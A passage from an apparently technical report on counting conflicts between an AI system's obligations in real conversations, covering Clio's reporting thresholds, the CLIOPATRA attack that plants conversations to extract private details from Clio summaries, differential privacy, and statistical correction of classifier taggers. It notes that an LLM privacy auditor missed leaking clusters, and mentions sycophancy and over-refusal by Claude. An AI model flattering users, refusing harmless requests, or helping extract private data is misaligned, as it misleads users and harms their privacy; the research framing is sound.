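Cluster descriptions can exaggerate too. Clio's prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Anthropic notes that Clio may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Adding up the sizes of all clusters with "sycophancy" in their names therefore won't give a usable conflict rate.

### How minimum sizes remove rare conflicts

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours, even very consequential ones. Minimum cluster sizes are one reason. Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Suppose a team applies the same minimum to the 60 conflicts between reassurance and honesty, but reports them separately for each topic:

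| Topic | Conversations with the conflict | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 14 | nothing |
| Business plans | 13 | nothing |
| School essays | 11 | nothing |
| Songs | 9 | nothing |
| Health | 8 | nothing |
| Relationships | 5 | nothing |
| **All topics** | **60** | **nothing** |

The conflict occurs in 60 conversations, four times the minimum of 15, but the report omits it because no single topic reaches 15. A type of conflict ten times as common, with the same mix of topics, would have at least 50 conversations in every topic, so the team would report all 600. Readers would see 600 conflicts of one type and none of the other, when the true ratio is ten to one.

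The team should therefore count each conflict type across all topics first and break the count down by topic only if the numbers are large enough. It should also publish "fewer than 15" instead of a zero or a blank. In a sample of 250,000, fewer than 15 cases means at most 5.6 per 100,000 in the sample, or about 9 per 100,000 in the traffic after allowing for sampling error. If a type falls short only because too few accounts triggered it, the team should say so, since there could still be 15 or more cases.

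Sometimes a reader can work out the missing number. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 have low frustration and 29% have medium, so the remaining conversation must have high frustration. If several numbers are missing, subtraction gives only their sum. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation unless the number leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

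Totalling across topics isn't enough for the rarest conflicts. Type C, the request for help with mass killing, comes up once in a million turns, so the team would need about 22 million turns to have a 95% chance of at least 15 cases. At Clio's estimated price, that would cost roughly $11,000, which a large developer can afford. But even a very accurate tagger would produce more false alarms than real cases.

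Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the audit when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A developer could count severe conflicts the same way, with a small team reviewing the cases and publishing only the total.

### The dispute over leaks

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private information from Clio's published summaries by adding their own conversations to the data. They ran a local copy of Clio on public WildChat conversations and added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn a disease mentioned in the chat.

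With Claude models running the system, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed without seeing the summaries. In a more cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only when a summary matched the target. With Claude, it answered for 17% of targets, all correctly. With Qwen, the most vulnerable of the four model families tested, it answered for 65%, nearly all correctly.

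The attack became much less successful as the dataset grew. In tests with Claude where the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack produced answers for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even in the largest set, the answers were all correct. In a separate check across the four model families, the privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score.

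Annamalai and colleagues say that when they reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and listed measures it was exploring, such as better filtering and restricted access. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know the research question or sampling dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling, the minimum sizes, and both automated and human review. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results. They could not, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimum sizes substantially.

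Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have the motive and the inside knowledge to plant conversations. Anthropic's appendix considers planted conversations and malicious researchers, but as two separate cases. Annamalai and colleagues add that the protection now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert many conversations, potentially millions, and that malicious actors reportedly do this already.

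The experiments used synthetic targets and smaller datasets than Anthropic's pilot, and no human reviewed the summaries, so they don't show that anyone has extracted a real user's medical history from Clio. But 2% would still be a serious failure for a system meant to protect everyone's privacy, and the auditor's results suggest that having another language model check the output isn't a reliable fix.

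Counting conflicts without publishing any descriptions can avoid much of this risk. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, as Annamalai and colleagues describe it, assigns chats to predefined labels and publishes only results aggregated over at least 100 users. They consider it less vulnerable than Clio, although planted chats could still help a small group reach the minimum. Higher minimums also hide more conflicts. The 60 cases in which reassurance conflicted with honesty come from at most 60 users, so under a 100-user rule the team couldn't publish even that total.

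### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a language model follows its instructions. It limits how much any one record can affect what gets published. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one conversation, M a randomised method of producing results, and E any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every E:

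*Pr[M(x) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in E] + δ*

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a usually tiny allowance for exceptions. With δ = 0, including someone's conversation can make any published result at most about 1.11 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.72 times as likely when ε = 1.

To protect a count, the team adds a random whole number to it before publishing. The discrete Laplace method picks the number k with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), so that small changes are more likely than large ones. With ε = 1, at least 95% of published counts are within 3 of the true count, and with ε = 0.1, within 30:

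| True count | Published with ε = 1 | Published with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |
| 60 | 57 to 63 | 30 to 90 |
| 6,000 | 5,997 to 6,003 | 5,970 to 6,030 |

The privacy noise is the same size whatever the count, so it barely affects counts of common conflicts but can make a single count of a rare one useless. For a count of 60 conflicts, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 8. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hardly matters, but with ε = 0.1 it is about 14, which is larger than the sampling error.

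Differential privacy still has an important advantage over minimum sizes when the list of conflict types is fixed in advance. The team can publish a noisy count for every type, however rare, because the list itself reveals nothing about users. The noise averages zero, so the team can add counts from successive samples. If a type has 60 conflicts in each of twelve monthly samples, the total is 720 and the noise at ε = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 49, or 7% of the total. With a minimum size of 100, the team could publish none of the twelve counts. The team must keep any negative counts, because changing them to zero would make rare types look more common than they are.

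Counting a turn under every type it triggers requires more noise. If one turn can appear under five types, removing it can change five counts, so the noise on each must be five times as large for the same ε. A team might allow at most two types per turn and accept a slight undercount. The ε values also add up across each set of results from the same conversations, so rewording a question and publishing the results again weakens the privacy guarantee.

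*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) applies differential privacy to a system modelled on Clio. It finds cluster centres with differentially private k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. It then samples each remaining cluster, and a language model assigns each sampled conversation up to five keywords from a preset list. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals, and a second model writes the summary using only the top keywords. This model never receives users' messages, so it couldn't repeat one even if it failed to follow all its privacy instructions. Because of the threshold, Urania's summaries, like Clio's, will miss small groups.

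Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models and ε = 25, 48% of the attacker's cautious answers were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. This shows that noise helps in practice, but the formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless, since e^25 is about 72 billion. Annamalai and colleagues chose high values mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor, and say that such values would likely protect users inadequately. Kairouz co-wrote both the attack paper and the Urania paper, so this comparison isn't fully independent of Urania's designers.

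It is less clear how much useful detail Urania loses. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image prompts, uses Urania and reports that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones. But Annamalai and colleagues report substantial losses on several measures, including the number of topics covered. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer private system, says that most existing methods publish noisy counts for one attribute at a time. A developer using such methods could estimate its conflicts by type and its traffic by product, but not the number of conflicts of each type within each product.

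Urania's guarantee also protects single conversations rather than people. With ε = 0.1, someone who has 20 conversations in the data can change the likelihood of a result by a factor of up to about 7.4, compared with 1.11 for someone with one. The noise also doesn't protect the count from fake conversations. If someone adds 1,000 fake conversations containing conflicts to the sample, the published count rises by about 1,000.

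## Tagging conflicts with a classifier and correcting its errors

The sampling calculations assumed that every label was correct. But a developer with millions of turns leaves most of the labelling to a *tagger*, a classifier that marks whether a turn triggers a conflict. The tagger is usually a language model with a written prompt, and it makes mistakes. If a conflict is rare, a tagger that is right 99% of the time can report nearly six times as many conflicts as there are, so the developer has to measure the tagger's errors and correct for them.

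### What the tagger has to decide

For each turn, the tagger should name the two obligations, state what each one requires in this situation, and decide whether any reply could meet both. A tagger asked only "Is there a conflict here?" is more likely to base its label on the topic. The written answers also help a reviewer find out why a label is wrong.

Before tagging anything, a team can test its definition of a conflict on a few short cases. Suppose a landlord mentions that her lodger was once four months late with his rent, then asks the AI system for a reference letter stating that he always paid on time. The system can't include that statement and also be honest with the next landlord, so this case is a conflict.

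Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Giving the limit both helps the user and helps prevent an overdose, so the two obligations don't conflict. A classifier that detects dangerous topics would probably still tag the turn as a conflict.

A harder case is a user who tells an agent to delete "the old photos folder" when two folders fit the description and one holds the only copies of her wedding pictures. Deleting the wrong folder would destroy those pictures, and deleting neither would ignore her instruction. Most teams would not count this as a conflict, because the agent can ask which folder she means and she can answer in a few seconds. But if she has written that she is boarding a flight and needs the space cleared before she lands, she couldn't answer in time, and the conflict is real.

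The labelling guide therefore needs a rule about clarifying questions. A sensible one is that a question resolves the conflict unless the prefix shows that the user can't answer in time or that the operator has forbidden questions. Other teams may use a different rule, so it helps to give turns resolved this way their own label, so that readers can add them back to the conflict count.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) includes a conflict-detection prompt that defines conflict strictly. Kariyappa and Suh wrote it for a monitor that checks the conversation while the model composes its answer. The monitor must identify the two conflicting instructions and which takes precedence. It may report a conflict only if following the latest message "would violate a visible earlier higher-priority instruction".

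One of their examples shows why the definition has to refer to the situation. An operator forbids the model to share project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. The model can report the question if the user asked for a summary of new emails, but if the user asked it to respond to them, the same email becomes a request for something the operator has forbidden.

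This definition is too narrow for a frequency count. It would miss the landlord's letter unless the operator had written something about honesty, because the rule against deceiving people comes from the specification and isn't visible in the conversation. It would also miss two incompatible requests from the same user, since neither outranks the other. A team can keep the format, replace "higher-priority instruction" with its own list of obligations, and ignore the ranking.

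### Why the tagger should read the prefix

A conflict may not be visible in a good reply. Suppose the model writes the landlord a warm letter about a quiet, tidy lodger and doesn't mention the rent. Someone who read only the letter would see nothing unusual. If the team tagged replies, the measured conflict rate would fall as the model improved, even if users kept sending the same requests.

Kariyappa and Suh use a second prompt to have a model review a drafted reply. They instruct this model to judge the user's request separately from the reply, because a request can conflict with an instruction even when the reply correctly ignores the conflicting part.

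They tested both prompts on planted conflicts with three models and two kinds of task. In all six comparisons, the prompt that included the draft found fewer conflicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, it found 88.7% of conflicts over rules such as word counts and required words, while the prompt that included only the conversation found 98.2%. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so including the draft may not fully explain the gap.

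A model can recognise conflicts that it handles badly, so a developer can still use it to tag them. In another test, the operator required English, and the user asked the model to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma-4-31B-IT stuck to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. When asked directly whether the messages conflicted, the same model was right nearly every time.

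In agent runs, a conflict can appear after the user's message, as in the airline case. The team can rerun the tagger after each tool result, such as an email or a reply from customer service, giving it only the transcript up to and including that result. Kariyappa and Suh's first prompt already covers tool messages as well as user messages.

### Checking the tagger against people

To validate a tagger, at least two people should label the same prefixes independently, without seeing the reply or the tagger's answer. They will agree on almost everything, because most turns obviously contain no conflict. Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 conflicts in 10,000 turns and have ten in common. They agree on 99.8% of turns, but kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is only 0.5.

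If reviewers disagree this much, the team doesn't yet have a standard to test the tagger against. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people either agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. Here the team has to supply that procedure, and the right one depends on what the reviewers disagree about.

Some disagreements are slips that are easy to correct, such as when one reviewer missed the earlier message about the late rent. Others come from different readings of the specification. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, three model judges agreed only moderately, and most of their disagreements were of this second kind. Whoever owns the specification should decide how to read it, and the team should add the decision to the guide and relabel the affected turns.

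If reviewers disagree about whether any reply could meet both obligations, a reviewer who thinks such a reply exists should write it. If the others accept it, there is no conflict. If they reject it, they have to say which obligation it fails, which often turns a vague dispute into a question about the specification.

Careful people will still disagree about some cases. Kariyappa and Suh removed failures from their analysis when the instruction was ambiguous, which makes sense for studying why models fail. In a frequency count, dropping disputed turns hides how much the result depends on judgment, so it is better to report a range. Ten turns were marked by both of the reviewers above, and 30 were marked by at least one, so the conflict rate is between 0.1% and 0.3%, depending on whether a turn must be marked by both reviewers to count.

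The team also has to choose which turns people check. Checking only the flagged turns takes the least work but, as with sampling, leaves out the conflicts that the tagger missed. Medical testing has the same problem. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that estimating a test's error rates usually requires confirming every subject's true state, but in practice usually only those who test positive get the confirmatory test.

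The team therefore also needs a random sample that includes turns the tagger did not flag. Flagged cases are still worth checking because they show what causes false alarms. If half of the false alarms are questions about medicine doses, the team can add an example to the tagger's prompt.

### Correcting the flagged share

Tagger errors come in two kinds, which the team measures with two numbers. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of true conflicts that the tagger flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of non-conflicts that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true conflict rate, the share of turns that the tagger flags, q, consists of the conflicts it catches and the harmless turns it flags by mistake:

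*q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)*

Collecting the terms with p gives:

*q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)*

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

*p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)*

The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it.

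Suppose the true conflict rate is 0.2%, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%. In 100,000 turns:

| | Conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The tagger flags 1.18% of turns, nearly six times the true rate of 0.2%, and only about 15% of its flags are correct. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.01178 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.002.

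The correction works because we put in the exact specificity. If specificity is really 98.9%, the tagger flags 1.28% of turns. A team that still assumes 99% gets (0.01278 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or about 0.31%, when the true rate is 0.2%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity has therefore made the estimate more than 0.1 points, or over half, too high.

Underestimating specificity is just as bad. If the team assumes 99% but the true figure is 99.2%, the tagger flags about 0.98% of turns. That is less than the 1% the team expects from false alarms alone, so the corrected rate is negative. The Bristol Vaccine Centre notes in its software documentation that the correction fails whenever the flagged share falls outside the range from 1 − Sp to Se, and that exact error rates are very hard to obtain.

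Errors in sensitivity matter less here. A team that assumes a sensitivity of 80% when it is actually 90% would estimate a conflict rate of 0.23% instead of 0.2%. But the error can be large if the team measures sensitivity on easy cases. Suppose a tagger catches 95% of blunt conflicts, such as "answer in English" against "answer in French", but only 60% of the conflicts in real traffic. If the true rate were 0.2%, a team using the 95% figure would estimate about 0.13%.

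### How large the validation sample has to be

Lee and colleagues, who recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for language-model judges, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If the tagger has labelled n turns, and people have labelled m₀ non-conflicts and m₁ conflicts to measure its error rates, then:

*variance of p = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²*

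To calculate the confidence interval, they also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a tagger that catches 20 out of 20 conflicts isn't treated as perfect.

Suppose the team tags a million turns with the classifier and has people label a separate random sample of 10,000, which contains 20 conflicts. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.11 percentage points, more than half the rate. Uncertainty about the classifier's specificity accounts for 97% of the variance, so tagging more turns would barely reduce the error.

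The team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the tagger. The 20 conflicts in 10,000 hand-labelled turns give an estimate of 0.2%, with a standard error of 0.045 percentage points. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate, the team would need about 50,000 human labels if it used them alone, but about 318,000 if it used them to correct the tagger.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge works better than human labels alone. For a conflict rate of 0.2% and a sensitivity of 90%, the condition requires a specificity above about 99.86%, so the false-alarm rate must be lower than the conflict rate itself. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

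Published accuracy figures are rarely precise enough to show whether a tagger is accurate enough to use. Kariyappa and Suh's best result for rule conflicts, with Gemma, was 539 of 541 conflicts detected and one unnecessary warning in 541 harmless conversations. If 0.2% of conversations contained a conflict, about half of the flags would be correct at those error rates. But one error in 541 is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.005% to 1%, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 16% to 98%. The count of unnecessary warnings also excludes those a judge considered defensible, and the test conversations didn't come from real use.

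A validation sample of a few hundred turns can reveal a bad tagger, but it is too small to confirm that a tagger is good enough for a rare conflict. It is often best to improve specificity first, for example by having a stronger model recheck every flagged turn. If the recheck removed all but 50 of the 998 false alarms and lost nine of the 180 real conflicts, the correction would need about 26,000 human labels instead of 318,000. That is roughly half the number needed when using human labels alone.

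### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) also combines many machine labels with a few human ones, but it doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the machine's average and subtract its average error, which they measure on a sample that people have labelled too:

*rate = share flagged in all the traffic − (share flagged in the human-labelled sample − share of real conflicts in that sample)*

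They call the part in brackets the *rectifier*. Suppose the tagger flags 1.18% of a million turns. In a random sample of 10,000 other turns, it flags 118 and people find 20 conflicts. The rectifier is (118 − 20) / 10,000 = 0.98%, and the estimated rate is 1.18% − 0.98% = 0.20%.

The 95% interval adds the uncertainty of the two parts:

*rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the tagger's errors / number of human labels + variance of its flags / number of machine labels)*

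If the tagger is accurate, its errors vary much less than the true labels do, and the interval is narrower than one from human labels alone. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labelled images with PPI, compared with 449 using human labels alone. Treating the machine's labels as correct gave intervals that missed the true value in all their applications.

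Spiral galaxies are common, though, and conflicts aren't. In the example, false alarms make the tagger's errors vary about five times as much as the true labels, so PPI gives a worse interval than ignoring the tagger. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges that the original method can do this when predictions are inaccurate. The paper adds a weight λ that controls how much the machine labels count:

*rate = share of real conflicts in the human-labelled sample + λ × (share flagged in all the traffic − share flagged in the human-labelled sample)*

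With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. The method sets λ to minimize the variance. In the example the best value is about 0.15, so the estimate makes little use of the tagger.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is equivalent in large samples to a calculation that is easier to explain:

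*rate = share flagged × share of flagged turns that are real + share unflagged × share of unflagged turns that are real*

In the example, this is 1.18% × 15.3% + 98.82% × 0.02% = 0.18% + 0.02% = 0.2%. They also prove that no comparable method has a lower variance in large samples, and that ordinary PPI always does at least as well as the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random sample.

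Here is how the methods compare for a true rate of 0.2%, with the original tagger and enough machine labels that only the human ones limit precision:

| Method | Standard error with 10,000 human labels | Human labels needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.045 points | 50,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.113 points | 318,000 |
| PPI | 0.100 points | 252,000 |
| PPI++ | 0.042 points | 43,000 |

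PPI++ needs about 14% fewer human labels. If the stronger model rechecked the flags, PPI++ would need two thirds fewer, or about 17,000.

The gains in published tests are usually larger than 14%, because those tests measure something more common. Chen and colleagues used real votes from Chatbot Arena, where the true rates were close to 50%, and gave each method human labels for a tenth of the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. Intervals from uncorrected machine labels in some cases never contained it. The lowest true rate in Chen and colleagues' simulations was 10%, fifty times the rate in our example.

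### When the intervals can be trusted

PPI and PPI++ require human labels from a random sample of the same traffic. A validation set made up of half conflicts, so that reviewers see enough of them, would bias the estimate. In such a set, the example tagger's missed conflicts make up 5% of all turns and its false flags make up 0.5%. PPI would add the difference, 4.5 points, to the 1.18% of traffic that the tagger flags, giving an estimated conflict rate of 5.7%, about 28 times the true rate.

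The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.2%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many conflicts the set contains. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and in their simulations it stays unbiased when the share of positive cases differs between the two sets, while PPI doesn't. However, the correction requires the tagger's error rates to be the same in both sets. They often differ when the conflicts are hand-picked, because people tend to pick clear ones. A team can still use PPI after oversampling likely conflicts if it weights the labels as in stratified sampling.

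A classifier's error rates can also differ between the models a team wants to compare. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. He measured each judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgment. The judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one such comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

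This is mainly a danger when measuring f_c, the share of conflicts that a model handles badly, because the judge then reads the replies. The danger is smaller for a tagger that reads only prefixes, though these still contain the model's earlier replies.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected estimate. This is good advice, but it isn't enough when conflicts are rare. The example tagger has a J of 0.89, far higher than any judge's in his biology test, and its corrected rate was still useless with 10,000 human labels. A team should also compare the tagger's false-alarm rate with the conflict rate it expects.

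Intervals can also be too narrow, which is worse than too wide because the result looks precise. One cause is testing the tagger on the labels used to build it. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this by fitting the predictor to the same human labels that later corrected it. When a tenth of the data had labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Rewriting a tagger's prompt until its output matches the validation labels can have the same effect.

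The usual solution is *cross-fitting*. The team splits the human labels into several parts, builds the tagger on all but one, and measures the tagger's errors on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has been left out once. In the simulations, coverage returned to nearly 95% once a fifth of the data had labels. If the tagger is a prompt, it is simpler to set some labels aside and not look at them until the wording is final.

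Ignoring clustering has a similar effect. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested PPI++ on broadcast frames, which closely resemble other frames from the same broadcast. Intervals that treated the frames as independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of trials. Intervals that accounted for the clusters contained it in 93% to 95% of trials, except in one setting where few clusters had labels and the figure was 88%. In a conflict count, the clusters to account for are users.

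The formulas also assume large samples, and even thousands of labels can be too few when a conflict is rare. If the team checks a larger share of flagged turns than unflagged ones, the example on paper needs only about 8,400 human labels for a 10% error. But the team would expect to find just one or two conflicts among the roughly 6,400 unflagged turns it checked. Quite often it would find none, and the estimate would then look too precise, as in stratified sampling. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine predictions to choose what people label, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events, meaning that its intervals contained the truth much less often than they should.

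The remedy is again to put an upper bound on the rate among unflagged turns. If people review 6,400 of these turns and find no conflict, the bound is about 0.05%. Together with the 0.18% from the flagged turns, the total could be as high as 0.23%, before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged part.

These calculations hold for only one version of the tagger. Dobi and colleagues warn that a language model's labels can drift when its provider updates the model, the content changes or the policy changes, and they recommend regular checks against human judgment. Someone reading individual labels might not notice a drop in specificity large enough to distort the corrected rate. A team should keep the model and prompt fixed while it compares rates over time, and measure the error rates again if it changes either one.

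## What has been measured in real conversations

Nobody seems to have published the share of real turns in which an AI system's obligations conflict. Researchers have instead counted tensions between a user's own values, conversations in which Claude resists what a user values, and conversations about subjects such as suicide, where a conflict is more likely than usual. None of these figures can be used directly as w_c, but one suggests a rough minimum for one type of conflict.

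### Tensions between a user's own values

The closest thing to a direct count is in an appendix to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), a paper about fitting a model's advice to individual users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh took 10,000 English requests from WildChat, each the first message of a conversation. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out the requests for personal advice and label the values at stake.

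Of the 10,000 requests, 92 (0.9%) sought personal advice, and 23 of those contained a value tension. Those 23 make up 25% of the advice requests (95% interval: 17.3% to 34.7%) and 0.23% of all requests (about 0.15% to 0.35%). The first percentage is more than 100 times the second, so anyone who quotes the 25% should add that it applies only to advice requests.

The labels follow a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and distant ones tend to conflict. The circle's four quadrants are openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. For each request, GPT-4o-mini rated every value as absent, somewhat relevant or central. A request counted as containing a tension if its central values came from more than one quadrant.

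This test is loose, because neighbouring quadrants aren't opposed to each other, and even values from opposite quadrants can be compatible. If a woman asks how to get a raise to support her parents, achievement and caring are both central, but a raise serves both.

A tension between a user's values is also different from a conflict between the system's obligations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model write the scenarios for their main experiments. In one, someone who coordinates medicine deliveries for older neighbours is offered a six-month residency, and the person's values of independence and care conflict. An AI system can still lay out both options helpfully and honestly, so its own obligations don't conflict.

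The system's obligations can also conflict when the user feels no tension. The landlord who wants a false reference for her lodger may feel none, but the system can't give her the letter and be honest. Her request would have been left out of the count anyway, because she isn't asking for advice.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh call their estimate intentionally conservative because it leaves out tensions in other kinds of request and tensions that appear only later in a conversation. However, they describe no human check of these labels, and their intervals cover only sampling error. If GPT-4o-mini mistook one ordinary request in 300 for a request for advice, about 33 of the 92 would be false positives. Since errors are possible in both directions, the true rate at which obligations conflict could be higher or lower than 0.23%.

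### When Claude resists the user

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, looked at how Claude responds to the values that users express. It started with 700,000 conversations from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, held between 18 and 25 February 2025. About 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model filtered out conversations in which Claude's replies relied mainly on facts, which left 308,210 subjective ones (44%). People checked a sample of these decisions and found 94% correct.

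Claude then listed the values in each remaining conversation, using the privacy-preserving methods of Clio. Claude's values included any normative consideration that seemed to guide a reply, whether stated or implied, while users' values counted only if explicitly stated. This produced 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Zhang and colleagues later drew their pairs from the list of Claude's values. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

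Claude's most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These figures don't measure how often the values conflict.

The labels for how Claude responded to the user's values are more informative. Huang and colleagues report that Claude strongly supported those values in 28.2% of the subjective conversations, mildly supported them in 14.5%, neutrally acknowledged them in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6%, mildly resisted them in 2.4% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. *Reframing* means accepting the user's main concern while suggesting another way to see it. *Strong resistance* means refusing the request or actively promoting opposing values.

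Altogether, Claude resisted in 5.4% of the subjective conversations, or about 16,600 of them. That is 2.4% of the original 700,000 if it never resisted in the conversations the filter removed. The filter may also have removed some conflicts, since factual requests can contain them too, as when the developer wants only a translation of a false sentence about New Zealand's capital.

The six shares add up to 64.3%, which should be the share of conversations in which the user expressed any values. But in a separate count from the same study, only 45.1% of conversations contained stated user values. The model that labelled the responses probably also counted values that users had only implied. The two counts differ by nearly a fifth of the conversations, so the shares of support and resistance depend on what counts as a user expressing a value.

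Strong resistance was most typical when users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", often while trying to get harmful or explicit content. Helping the user and preventing harm conflict in many of these conversations. But some of the resistance may have occurred without such a conflict, as when a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

Counting resistance also misses every conflict that Claude settles in the user's favour. Writing the landlord's false reference would probably count as strong support, as would telling the author of a dull novel that her book was brilliant. Huang and colleagues found that Claude repeated a value the user had expressed in 20.1% of supportive interactions, compared with 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. They can't say how much of this repetition was appropriate and how much was *sycophancy*, which means agreeing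 with or flattering users instead of being frank with them.

Resistance can be used to detect conflicts, but it catches only those that Claude settles against the user. If Claude resists only when there is a conflict, and does so in 90% of conflicts, then a 5.4% resistance rate means that 6% of the subjective conversations contain a conflict. If it resists in half of conflicts, the figure is 10.8%. Nobody has measured the share of conflicts in which Claude resists, and it changes with the model.

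Reframing, which was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, is harder to interpret. When it works, one reply is both honest and respectful of what the user cares about, which suggests that the obligations didn't conflict. When the user only wanted agreement, reframing is a gentle refusal. Adding the 6.6% for reframing to the 5.4% would therefore count many conversations without a conflict, but leaving it out misses some that have one.

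### Situations where a conflict is likely

Developers have published more about how often certain situations arise. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that psychosis or mania, emotional attachment and suicide each came up in at most 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI had just made its Model Spec more explicit that the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, respect users' relationships with other people, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

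Any of these duties can conflict with doing what the user asks. A user may want the model to confirm that a neighbour is reading their thoughts, replace their friends, or say which dose of a drug is lethal.

But many conversations of this kind contain no conflict. In one example OpenAI published, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and asks how to make it stop. The model replies that no aircraft can do this, offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests people to call. The user asked for relief, and the model could help without endorsing the belief. If the user had asked it to confirm that the planes were targeting them, the model couldn't honestly have done so.

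The published rates may be too high. OpenAI says in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and its announcement doesn't mention any correction for them. This matters most for psychosis and mania, the rarest of the three categories.

OpenAI estimates that, in real traffic, an update to GPT-5 reduced ChatGPT responses that fall short of its standards by 65% for mental health, 65% for suicide and about 80% for emotional reliance. It doesn't say how often ChatGPT fell short before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

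*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. This is far above any of OpenAI's message rates, but it doesn't mean Claude's users are more distressed, because the paper counted whole conversations rather than messages and included severe crises of any cause. As in OpenAI's categories, a vulnerable user may ask for something the model can give without breaking any other obligation.

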